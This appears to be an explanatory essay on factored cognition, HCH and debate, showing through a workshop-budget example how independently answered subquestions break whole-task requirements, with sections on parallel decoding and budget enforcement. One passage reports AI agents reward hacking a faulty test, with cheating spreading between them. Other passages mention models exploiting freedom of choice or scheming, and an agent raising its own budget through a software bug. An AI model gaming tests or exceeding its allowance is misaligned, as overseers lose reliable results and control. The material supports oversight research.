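# Whole-task requirements and conflicting choices when parts of a question are answered independently

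## What are independently answered branches, and what do they leave without an owner?

Some methods for supervising AI systems split a large question into smaller ones, have separate people or models answer each one without seeing the others' work, and then combine the answers. The general idea, called factored cognition, is to solve or judge a hard problem through many small, mostly independent tasks, each done with limited context. The splitting produces a tree with the original question at its root. Any step that asks subquestions and combines their answers is a parent, and a subquestion together with all the work done to answer it is a branch. Coding agents today often have the same structure, with a main model giving parts of a job to sub-agents, but much of the theory comes from people who were worried about oversight.

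### Why split a question at all

An overseer usually trains or checks an AI system by judging its output. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks where this fails because they are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of them to judge someone else's attempt. An overseer could judge an economic policy by waiting several years and looking at growth, but feedback that slow is nearly useless for training. The usual shortcut is to train on something measurable that tends to go along with the real goal. But a system trained hard enough on user satisfaction, for example, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

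Even a well-explained answer may not help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) notes that an answer can contain a flaw too subtle for a person to detect, and that if a second system points out the flaw, the person may be unable to judge the criticism either.

The problem has become more pressing as AI systems take on research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examine tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. Training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They consider two ways forward. One is to train on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. The other is to split the task into pieces, which helps only if people can judge each piece more reliably than the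 whole. The paper leaves open how far that holds for alignment research.

### Factored cognition, HCH and debate

Ought's project page *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea, which the research organisation worked on for years, with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you get its answer at once. If every copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, the first two levels contain 10,100 helpers, none of whom has thought for more than 15 minutes or knows the big picture. How much difficult thinking people can divide up in this way is an empirical question. Ought explains that the approach is attractive for oversight because a supervisor can look at the individual steps of the reasoning as well as the final result.

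Taken to its limit, the thought experiment becomes HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would with the machine at hand, so the person is in effect consulting an endless chain of copies. Nobody can build HCH, but it is a precise definition of what a person's judgement might amount to with unlimited help. Iterated amplification, the method that Christiano and colleagues proposed, is a trainable approximation of it. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined result. Christiano and colleagues left out the network component that would have let the questions in a batch influence one another, because they thought questions ought to be independent. They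 tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, and used a hand-written algorithm instead of a person to split the questions. The method trained well on these problems, but the experiments did not show whether people can split messier ones. The researchers also acknowledged that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole, and hoped the trained model would find its own more holistic methods.

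In debate, two AI debaters argue before a human judge. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees the full tree of considerations about beaches, weather and flights, only the one path through it that two strong opponents chose to argue over. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, that path is good evidence about the rest of the tree. In amplification an independent copy answers each subquestion, whereas debaters answer subquestions while defending an answer to the original question, so they have the whole question in view even when the judge does not. The judge's narrow view is still a problem because many judgements require combining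 several lines of evidence, and a debate follows only one. *AI safety via debate* suggests that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but Irving and colleagues were unsure about other cases.

### What independence buys

The best-measured gain from answering parts independently is a short context, meaning the text a model has in front of it as it works. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone and with other text, which was either a long passage of Shakespeare before the problem, an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, or a second problem in the same message. With the other text, the models usually wrote much less reasoning, up to 74% less. When two Olympiad mathematics problems shared a message,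 Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 62.4%. In a related model, putting Shakespeare before the problem shortened the reasoning up to the first candidate answer by about 12%, and the reasoning after it, where double-checking happens, by about 36%. Shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy much, though. The 74% cut came from Gemini 3 Flash Preview on a set of hard science questions, where its accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point.

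These results also count against keeping the whole task in one context so that nothing gets lost. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose context grows as they work, models missed explicit constraints, such as a required output format, more often in longer contexts. A single model given every requirement may therefore still overlook some. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) argues for separate contexts on the grounds that the difficulty for a model depends on the most text any one context window has to handle, rather than the total the job uses, and that self-contained subtasks should keep that maximum low.

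Independence also saves time. If no branch has to wait for another's result, a hundred 15-minute answers take 15 minutes in parallel instead of 25 hours in sequence.

Independence also allows a local check, a test of one branch that an overseer can run without seeing the others. An early motive for answering subquestions in fresh contexts was to keep hidden influences out of the reasoning that the overseer would read. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with a model from the Claude 1.3 generation. When the user suggested a wrong answer in the original question, accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points if the model reasoned step by step in a single context, but by only 9.2 points if it answered subquestions in separate ones. The model can't defer to a suggestion that the subquestion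 leaves out. However, accuracy on ordinary questions was somewhat lower with separate contexts (81.8% against 86.0%), and the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the omitted context.

Branches that cannot see each other cannot copy each other's faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which code could pass only by a cheat that the instructions forbade. The agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of them cheated. When it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating spread even when it was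 caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. Models differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid studied rule-breaking in code, so applying these results to honest mistakes in other kinds of work is an inference.

In the same experiments, when honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Isolating the branches would have blocked these warnings as well as the cheats.

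Separate contexts also don't make errors statistically independent. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each offering evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If all ten rest on the same theory of how such systems behave, they look very reassuring when counted as separate pieces of evidence, but they all fail together if the theory is wrong. Every paper can be correct within its stated uncertainty while the combined verdict is badly overconfident, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine parts like these. The problem in this example is a shared assumption that nobody allowed for, but independent answering also causes problems when branches should share an assumption and don't.

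### A workshop for $66,000

Suppose an organiser asks for a plan for a workshop that must cost at most $60,000. The parent splits the job into three branches, which return a venue at $24,000, catering at $15,000 and travel at $27,000. Each price is reasonable for what it covers, but the total is $66,000, which is $6,000 over the limit.

The $60,000 limit is a whole-task requirement, or global constraint, which is a condition on the combined answer that isn't assigned to any single subquestion. Keeping a consistent style across a long document written in parts is another. Even a careful overseer won't find the overrun by examining the venue quote, because only the total exceeds the limit. Repeating the limit to every branch wouldn't help much either, since $24,000 and the other two prices are each well under $60,000.

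The prices also rest on different assumptions. The venue quote is for 80 guests on weekdays, the catering quote is for 120 guests, and the travel quote is for a weekend. The organiser's request specified neither the number of guests nor the days, so each is an open choice point, a place where several answers are acceptable and the question does not specify which to use. Whoever priced the venue had to assume a number of guests, and reasonably chose 80. Because only the price went back to the parent, that number became an implicit choice, a decision made at an open choice point without being reported. The branches lacked a shared assumption set, the premises that all their answers must share to fit together, which here would include at least a headcount and a set of dates. As a result, the $66,000 total is not the price of any possible workshop, because it adds a room for 80 on weekdays to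 food for 120 and weekend fares.

Some current systems make it easy to lose choices in this way. In the design that *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes, a model calls itself to solve a subtask in a fresh context and returns only the final answer to the parent. The intermediate reasoning, where a remark like "assuming 80 guests" would most likely appear, is discarded. Such choices can be hard to find even when someone looks for them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes using AI agents to prove that a small operating system kernel is correct, reports that the agents kept making unstated assumptions about the goal, the form of the proofs and the intent of the code. Reviewing them all was infeasible, especially when a coordinator was directing many sub-agents. One bad assumption could leave the agents stuck for no visible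 reason, though starting a fresh agent and asking it to explain the state of the project often revealed it. The mismatches can be small. In one case from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a sub-agent returned file permissions as an integer, while the one writing the tests expected a string such as "755".

The workshop plan fails in two ways. Nobody owns the budget, and the headcount and the dates each have several owners who settled them differently. These failures can occur separately, so a remedy can fix one and miss the other, whether it means settling choices in advance, asking again to test consistency, reconciling the finished answers or checking the assembled whole. If all three branches had assumed 80 guests on weekdays, their prices would have been for a single event but could still have exceeded the budget, at $66,000. If the caterer had instead quoted $8,000 for the same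 120 guests, the total would have been $59,000. Anyone checking only the total would have approved that plan, even though the venue had no seats for 40 of the guests.

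## Why can every branch give an acceptable answer and the whole still fail?

The main reason to trust a recursive scheme is an argument by induction. Suppose that whoever is at the bottom of the tree answers small questions correctly, and that any parent given correct answers by its branches combines them into a correct answer. Then the parents just above the bottom are correct, then the parents above them, and so on up to the root. An overseer who accepts both suppositions can trust the root's answer without looking at the whole tree, which in HCH would be far too large to look at. But in the workshop plan, each of the three prices was correct for what it covered and the parent added them correctly, so something in this argument must have failed.

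### Where the induction breaks

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, turned the argument into a proof about HCH. The proof shows that a person who can only do short computations, but can consult ideal copies, could solve any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an enormous number of steps. Each question describes the complete state of the computer at some point in its run. The person works out the next step. If the computer stops there with a yes or a no, the person reports it. Otherwise the person asks a copy about the new state and passes on the copy's reply. The person's answer is right when the computer is about to stop, and at any earlier point it is right if the copy's answer is right, since the copy's question is one step closer to the end.

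A yes-or-no problem has one right answer, and each person in this proof asks only one subquestion, so no two branches have to fit together. That suits Hubinger's purpose, which was to find how hard a problem each oversight method could handle in principle. Most tasks that people would want to split up have more than one acceptable answer and require several subquestions whose answers must fit together.

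To see what goes wrong, write A(q) for the set of acceptable answers to a question q. A parent splits q into subquestions q₁ to qₖ, receives the answers a₁ to aₖ, and combines them with some rule f. The induction only works if the following holds at every parent:

if a₁ is in A(q₁), a₂ is in A(q₂), and so on up to aₖ, then f(a₁, …, aₖ) is in A(q).

If every subquestion has one right answer, the parent has only one combination to get right. But when subquestions have several acceptable answers each, the condition has to hold for every combination of them. Each answer being acceptable on its own doesn't guarantee this. The condition can still hold, as when a caterer can serve either of two desserts because both go with any venue. The induction therefore works only if each question has one right answer, or at least if its acceptable answers are interchangeable as far as the other branches are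 concerned.

The number of guests is not interchangeable in this way. Suppose the organiser would be equally happy with 80 or 120 guests, and with weekdays or a weekend. Each of the three branches then has four acceptable sets of assumptions to price, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Only four of these use the same headcount and days throughout. The other 60 don't describe a possible event, even though no branch has made a mistake. A more capable parent could not detect the mismatch from the prices alone, because the same three figures could have come from branches that all assumed 80 guests on weekdays or from branches that assumed different things.

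The theory of debate has a related gap. For prover-estimator debate, a recent version of the method, theorems show that the main debater's claims are correct most of the time if both sides play optimally. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that these theorems guarantee nothing for problems that have no perfect answer. It suggests proving a weaker property, honesty, so that a debate would at least return the model's best guess. This would be useful but would not fix the workshop plan, since 80 guests may well have been the venue branch's honest best guess. The agenda also covers tasks with several good solutions, where AISI is mainly concerned that a system might deliberately exploit its freedom of choice, but branches can produce an unusable plan without intending to.

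### How often independent choices agree

How likely are the branches to end up with the same assumption by luck? Suppose an open choice point has options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and n branches choose independently. All of them take the first option with probability p₁ⁿ, all take the second with probability p₂ⁿ, and so on, so

P(all agree) = p₁ⁿ + p₂ⁿ + …

Here n includes only the branches whose work depends on the choice. If three branches are each equally likely to assume 80 or 120 guests, all three agree 1 time in 4. If the same is true of the days, they agree on both 1 time in 16, which matches the 4 consistent combinations out of 64.

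Branches can easily disagree even when they strongly prefer one option rather than splitting evenly. If each branch takes the usual option 90% of the time, ten branches all agree only about 35% of the time. If the job contains five such choices, independent of one another, the branches agree on all five about 0.5% of the time. For a 90% chance of agreeing on all five, each branch would have to take the usual option about 99.8% of the time. A reviewer who looked at a few branches would mostly see the usual option and could easily conclude that all the branches were following a convention.

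In practice the branches are often copies of one model. Copies share the same probabilities but can still make different choices, because models usually draw their output at random from those probabilities. If ten copies receive an identical prompt and draw separately, the formula above applies exactly, with that model's probabilities in it. The copies will agree more often than ten people would only if the model's probabilities are more lopsided. If an operator instead has the model always take its most probable option, known as greedy decoding, identical prompts should lead to identical choices.

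But the branches don't have identical prompts. One is about a room and another about food, and either topic can shift what the model assumes. To find the chance of agreement, we multiply each option's probabilities across the branches and add the results. Suppose the venue and travel prompts lead the model to assume 80 guests 90% of the time, while the catering prompt leads it to assume 120 guests 90% of the time. The branches all agree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If all three prompts had made the same number 90% likely, it would have been 73%. Greedy decoding makes this case worse, because the venue and travel branches then always assume 80 guests and the catering branch always assumes 120. Running the tree again would give the same total, which could look like confirmation.

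Correlation helps when the prompts favor the same option. Suppose that for each choice there is a 50% chance that all ten branches follow one shared default, which is one option 90% of the time and the other 10%, and that otherwise they choose independently with the same 90/10 odds. The chance that they agree on one choice rises from 35% to 67%, and on all five from 0.5% to 14%. The branches would still disagree about something in six out of seven runs.

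### Words from two good translations

Machine translation researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to make their systems faster. Translation models normally produce one word at a time, each depending on the words before it. In *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) built a model that produces all the words at once. They compared the simplest version of this approach to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others have chosen. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. A model that chooses each word separately cannot allow both without also allowing "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". Gu and colleagues called this the multimodality problem, because the good translations form several separate groups, or modes, and the model mixes words from different ones.

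Part of their solution was to remove some of the options. They first trained an ordinary word-by-word model, then trained the parallel model on its translations instead of the human ones. The word-by-word model translates "Thank you" the same way every time, so the parallel model had fewer alternatives to mix up. However, these translations were worse than the human ones. In the best case, this approach combined with other techniques brought the parallel model to within 2 points of the word-by-word model on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality.

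Information theory has a measure of what gets lost when someone makes linked choices separately, called total correlation. It uses entropy, written H, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out how something turned out. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. For a group of uncertain items Y₁ to Yₙ, the total correlation is

C = H(Y₁) + … + H(Yₙ) − H(Y₁, …, Yₙ),

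that is, the uncertainty of the items taken one at a time minus the uncertainty of the whole group. It is zero when the items have nothing to do with each other. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, give the example of two blanks that should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. Each blank on its own has an entropy of one bit, which makes two, but the pair has only one bit between them because the first word settles the second. The total correlation is therefore one bit. Someone who fills in the blanks separately will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

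In the workshop, each branch makes two even choices, one about the guests and one about the days, so the three branches have six bits of choice in total. A consistent plan has only two, because every branch must make the same two choices. The four-bit difference is the agreement lost when the branches choose independently. Because the choices are even, each lost bit halves the chance of a consistent plan, so that chance is again 1 in 16.

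Much of the recent work on this measure concerns diffusion language models. These start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step, choosing each word from the probabilities for its own position. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that the error of such a step is the total correlation plus the errors at the individual positions. Better training can eliminate the errors at the individual positions, but it cannot reduce the total correlation. In an example from *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the answer has to be either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", and choosing the two words separately makes "Harry Wars" the most likely result. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to the requirement that words be chosen independently,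 not to the size of the network. By the same reasoning, putting a stronger model in each branch should improve the venue and catering quotes without necessarily making them fit together. A stronger model might be better at guessing the other branches' assumptions, or more likely to mention its own, but it still has no access to theirs.

*Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes total correlation, the amount of dependence that a parallel step ignores on average, from how often, and how badly, the step produces combinations that make no sense. Two choices can be closely linked even though every combination of them is usable. For example, the colours of the invitations and the menus might nearly always match when one person picks both, but a workshop with mismatched menus can still go ahead. Ignoring such a link is a problem for a split task only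 if the unusual combinations break something.

#### What the measurements show

Asadov and colleagues estimated the total correlation in four diffusion models, using blocks of four neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia articles and Python code. When only the block was blank, the average loss was between 0.5 and 1.8 bits, depending on the model. When everything after the block was blank as well, as it is when a model continues a text, the average was between 2.5 and 5.5 bits, presumably because there was no later text to help settle the choices. They also tried blocks of eight tokens in two of the models, and the average loss more than tripled. For one of the four models, the estimates did not measure the real loss on ordinary prose. For two others, they were typically too low by 0.4 to 1.1 bits on prose and when the rest of the text was blank.

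An overseer who inspects one part at a time can miss how the parts depend on each other. Suppose four fair coins are independent in one case and always land with exactly two heads in another. Each coin looks fair in both cases, so inspecting single coins can't distinguish them, but the total correlation is zero in the first case and about 1.4 bits in the second. In their experiments, Asadov and colleagues found that the loss was more predictable for real text. For three of the four models, the uncertainty at each position was enough to predict the loss to within about one bit, mostly because the loss tended to be about half the largest amount possible. They also note that nothing is lost if at most one position is uncertain, but this rule does not carry over to branches with different prompts, since one branch can be certain of 80 guests while another is equally certain of 120.

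*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this affects accuracy by comparing similar tasks that differ in how many answers are acceptable. In the fixed version of one task, a diffusion model had to replace the customer at a given place in a short queue. In the free version, it could replace any one customer. When the model filled in one position at a time, it was nearly perfect on the free version but scored below 50% on the fixed one. When it filled in many positions at once, its accuracy held steady on the fixed version and fell quickly on the free one. Further training brought accuracy on the fixed version close to 100%, even when the model filled in many positions at once, but accuracy on the free version still fell as that number increased.

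Two kinds of number puzzle showed a similar pattern. A Sudoku has one solution, whereas a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, has many. The model did better on Latin squares than on Sudokus when it worked one step at a time, but not when it worked in parallel. Having many possible solutions makes a task easier for a single worker, who can take any option and stick to it, but harder for workers who can't see each other's choices.

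The queue task also shows why identical choices are not always desirable. Suppose the queue has five people and exactly one must change. At each position, keeping the current person is the right choice 80% of the time. Greedy decoding therefore keeps all five people, and the task fails. Kang and colleagues proved that accuracy is zero whenever greedy decoding fills in more than two positions at a time by a fixed schedule, and experiments on simple lists agreed with their analysis. Drawing each choice at random with these probabilities works better, giving a 41% chance that exactly one person changes. The workshop would have the same difficulty if exactly one branch should budget for a projector, because branches that reason identically would all include it or all leave it out.

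This is the closest evidence here on copies of one model, but it concerns single words and list items, whereas a branch writes a long answer to its own prompt and the parent reads it before combining anything. The arithmetic applies to any set of independent choices, but the rates don't carry over because they depend on how many open choices the task has and how strongly the model prefers one option.

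### Would a shared goal solve the problem?

One could object that people who use well-aligned AI systems need not worry about this. People in organisations have trouble coordinating partly because they want different things, whereas copies of one helpful model would want the same things. Wei Dai made a strong version of this argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Coordination costs grow faster than the number of people in a company, which eventually stops the company from growing. Dai argued that almost all of these costs would go away if all the workers were AI systems aligned with the chief executive. The company would not have to monitor its workers or worry that they were pursuing their own interests, and nobody would gain by hiding information.

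Dai returned to the point in a later exchange about HCH with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thought HCH would fail for the same reasons bureaucracies do. Dai pointed out that economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient all assume that the participants have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies disappear from the models.

Wentworth drew a different conclusion from the same literature. Economists usually treat credit assignment, or working out who contributed what, as a matter of incentives. Wentworth expected the information from credit assignment to matter at least as much. People can learn from a price, for example, how much something is worth to others, and they need to know that even if they all share one goal. Wentworth had also worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly seemed to want the same thing but still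 had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to report their exposure to the virus honestly, but still spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they replaced the rules with a charge for each unit of risk.

Dai accepted that working out such information can take a lot of effort, but replied that this is not necessarily a problem in HCH, which has unlimited free labour. Dai asked why the difficulties of human organisations would remain if everyone is aligned and labour is free, but was not very confident about this argument and was sceptical of HCH for other reasons.

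The evidence in this exchange is thin on both sides. Dai relied on what economists put into their models, and Wentworth mostly on personal experience of groups whose members may have differed more than they showed. The workshop is a cleaner test because its branches have no competing interests. All three share the goal of a good event for the organiser, and none gains anything from 80 guests rather than 120, yet they still fail. Game theorists would call this a coordination game. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, and they will be fine if both keep left or both keep right, but their shared goal doesn't determine which side to take.

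So Dai's argument covers an important part of the problem but doesn't address this one. A shared goal would remove the haggling and the concealment, but not everything on Dai's 2019 list of problems that come from differing values, which includes "suboptimal Nash equilibria in general". A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, and a group can get stuck in a bad one even if its members all want the same thing. For instance, everyone may keep using an awkward file format because anyone who switched alone would produce files that the others couldn't open.

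Free labour doesn't help the venue branch either. However long its workers research room prices, they won't learn how many guests to expect, because nobody has decided yet. Extra workers could collect and compare every branch's assumptions, and this might well work. But the branches would then no longer be fully independent, and someone would have to get the right information to the right place, which is the part Wentworth expected to be hard.

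## Which whole-task requirements can be checked branch by branch?

Some requirements need more information to pass between branches than others. An overseer can check a spelling rule by reading each branch alone. Checking a budget requires one number from every branch. Finding clashes in a timetable requires comparing branches with each other, and judging whether a long argument is coherent may require reading most of the text.

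### Rules and totals

The easiest requirements to check are rules that apply to every branch in the same way, such as "use British spelling". If every branch follows the rule, and so does any text the parent adds, the whole document follows it. But the parent has to name the convention, so that each branch can be checked without comparing it to the others. "Keep the spelling consistent" isn't enough, because five branches in British spelling and five in American would each be consistent on their own. Some rules seem to apply to each branch separately but depend on the other branches. For example, a style guide may tell writers to spell out an abbreviation the first time it appears, but a branch can't know which abbreviations appeared in earlier branches.

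Checking a total takes a little more work, because every branch has to report its figure to the parent. In a deeper tree, each parent adds its own costs to its branches' figures and passes the sum up, so it only handles a short list of numbers. The same method works for word counts, and for checking that exactly one branch has budgeted for a projector. If branches run in parallel, the parent needs the longest time instead of the sum.

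The field of constraint programming, which builds software to find values that satisfy given conditions, has a precise account of why passing up subtotals works. Its researchers also use the term "global constraint", but for a long time they defined it only loosely. Thorstensen (2015), in *Structural Decompositions for Problems with Global Constraints*, quotes a traditional definition, "a constraint that captures a relation between a non-fixed number of variables", and calls such definitions somewhat vague. After a 2002 conference tutorial on the subject turned into a heated debate, Bessière and Van Hentenryck (2003), in *To Be or Not to Be . . . a Global Constraint*, proposed several exact definitions. Under the strictest, a constraint is semantically global if no set of constraints, each covering only some of its variables, allows exactly the same solutions.

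A sum is global in this sense. In the workshop plan, every pair of prices comes to less than $60,000, and only all three together go over. However, Bessière and Van Hentenryck point out that this changes if we may add new variables for the running subtotals. We can then replace one long sum with a chain of short ones:

x₁ + x₂ = z₂, z₂ + x₃ = z₃, and so on.

Each link involves only three numbers. Passing totals up a tree works the same way, so an overseer can check a budget one step at a time even though the limit applies to the whole task.

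### Three ways to enforce a budget

Noticing an overrun is easier than preventing one. Suppose the workshop's three branches now agree on the guests and the days, and each branch has two options. The costs below are in thousands of dollars, and the values are the organiser's ratings of the options.

| Branch | Dearer option | Cheaper option | Value lost per thousand saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | 24 (value 10) | 18 (value 7) | 1/2 |
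| Catering | 15 (value 6) | 12 (value 5) | 1/3 |
| Travel | 27 (value 11) | 21 (value 9) | 1/3 |

The three more expensive options cost 66 together, which is over the limit of 60. The best plan within the limit is to downgrade only travel, which brings the cost to 60 and gives a value of 25. Downgrading only the venue also brings the cost to 60, but gives a value of 24. Downgrading only catering doesn't save enough. The two options in any single branch aren't enough to show that travel is the one to downgrade.

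#### Fixed allotments

The parent can divide the money before the branches start. If the allotments add up to no more than 60 and every branch stays within its own, the total can't exceed 60. The induction argument that failed for the headcount works here, because any combination of answers within their allotments is acceptable. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for coding agents that delegate to other agents. If each agent's budget covers its own spending plus all the budgets it hands out, total spending stays within the root agent's budget. A program can check the allotments before any model runs.

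Ye and Tan (2026) argue for a similar rule in *Agent Contracts*. They describe a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. In their tests of delegation, sub-budgets never added up to more than the parent's budget. But software can't always hold an agent to its allotment, because the token count is available only after the model has used the tokens. Telling the model its limit isn't enough either, since models often exceed tight limits. A limit is easier to enforce in the workshop, because its branches return quotes and the parent can reject a quote before anyone pays.

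Fixed allotments can rule out good plans. If the parent gives each branch 20, the venue branch has to take its cheaper option and the travel branch can't afford either of its options, so the plan fails. Allotments of 24, 15 and 21, which also total 60, would have produced the best plan, but to choose them the parent would have needed to know the prices before asking the branches for them.

#### Running totals

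Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a more flexible scheme, in which the budget is a number of calls to human workers. A worker who delegates a subquestion sets the maximum number of calls it may use from the remaining budget. The answer comes back with the number of calls actually used, and only those are deducted from the worker's budget, which leaves the rest for the next subquestion.

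For the workshop, the result depends on which branch goes last. Suppose the parent offers each branch all the remaining budget, and the branch takes the most valuable option it can afford. If travel goes last, it has 21 left and takes its cheaper option, which gives the best plan. If the venue goes last, it has 18 left, and the plan has a value of 24. If catering goes last, it has only 9 left, which is too little for any catering option. The parent could prevent this by holding back enough for the cheapest option in each remaining branch, but it would again need some idea of the prices. Taking turns also loses the time saved by running the branches in parallel.

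Branches that run at the same time and share a balance can overspend it, even when each step looks reasonable. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a coordinator is allowed two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes A has failed and takes back its share. B spends that share too, and then A's payment goes through, making three payments when only two were allowed. Zhu and Wang propose keeping A's share reserved until there is proof of what happened to its payment.

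They also show that workers who lose contact with each other can safely spend only what the coordinator assigned exclusively to them beforehand, because leaving a unit of budget available to all of them risks overspending. Branches in factored cognition are out of contact by design, so if they spend money as they work, this result is a reason to give each one a fixed allotment.

Simple software bugs can also defeat a budget. *Concordat* (2026) reports that an early version of its system for coordinating language-model agents accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 budget overruns.

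#### Prices

The parent can set a fixed penalty per unit of budget used instead of dividing the budget among the branches. Each branch then picks the option with the highest value after subtracting the penalty for the amount of budget it uses. The branches need only the penalty rate and no information about each other. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this method to divide limited compute among many questions, so that the choice for each question becomes a separate problem.

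Everett set out the general method in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). It doesn't always find a solution, but Everett called it "fail-safe" because any solution it does find is a true one. A plan the branches choose at a given price is the best available for what it costs. If another plan had a higher value at the same or lower cost, it would also have a higher net value, so the branches would have chosen it instead.

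But there may be no price at which the branches choose the plan we want. In the workshop, the branches behave as follows:

- Below a price of 1/3 of a value point per thousand dollars, every branch takes its dearer option, and the total is 66.
- Between 1/3 and 1/2, catering and travel both downgrade. The total is 57 and the value 24.
- Above 1/2, every branch takes its cheaper option, and the total is 51.

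The best plan, which downgrades only travel, appears in none of these ranges. At exactly 1/3, catering and travel each gain as much as they lose by switching, so each branch has an open choice between its two options. The four possible combinations total 66, 63, 60 and 57, and only one is the best plan. If each branch tosses a coin, they find the best plan a quarter of the time and go over budget half the time.

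The tie comes from the round numbers in the example, but removing it doesn't necessarily help. If the cheaper travel option had a value of 9.1 instead of 9, travel would downgrade before catering as the price rose, and a price of about 0.32 would select the best plan. If its value were 8.9, catering would downgrade first. The total cost would then go from 66 to 63 to 57, and no price would select the best plan, which would still cost 60. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) noted in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* that suitable prices don't exist for many problems of practical interest. The standard conditions that guarantee them don't cover choices between separate options, such as two venues. A price may still lead to a plan close to the best.

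The parent also has to find the right price. *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual procedure, in which the parent raises the price when the total is too high, lowers it when there is money to spare, and asks every branch again. Suppose the parent starts with a price of zero and changes it by 0.05 for every thousand dollars over or under the limit. After the first round, the workshop's totals repeat the sequence 66, 51, 66, 57 forever. They average exactly 60, but no round comes to 60. Boyd and colleagues explain that answers guided by prices may not satisfy the shared limit in intermediate rounds, whereas answers within fixed allotments satisfy it in every round. If each branch's costs and benefits change smoothly and suitably with the amount it uses, the answers guided by prices settle on the best plan.

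*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) combines the two methods by using a price to set fixed allotments before the work starts. A language model estimates how many tokens each phase of a job needs to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential quality. From these estimates, the program draws a curve with diminishing returns for each phase, then finds the price at which the phases' demands add up to the budget. On 150 coding tasks with half the usual spending, this method kept 94.4% of the quality reached without a limit, compared with 88.1% when the model divided the budget itself. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so newer ones may be better at dividing a budget on their own. On a question-answering job with three phases, a nearly equal split was close to the best, so equal allotments aren't always as bad as they are for the workshop.

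### Comparing branches in pairs

Some requirements apply to pairs of branches. For example, two sessions can't use the same room at the same time, and two sections of a report shouldn't contradict each other. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n branches, which is 45 for ten branches and 4,950 for a hundred. A reviewer who compares every pair among a hundred branches and wrongly reports a conflict in only 1% of comparisons will raise about 50 false alarms.

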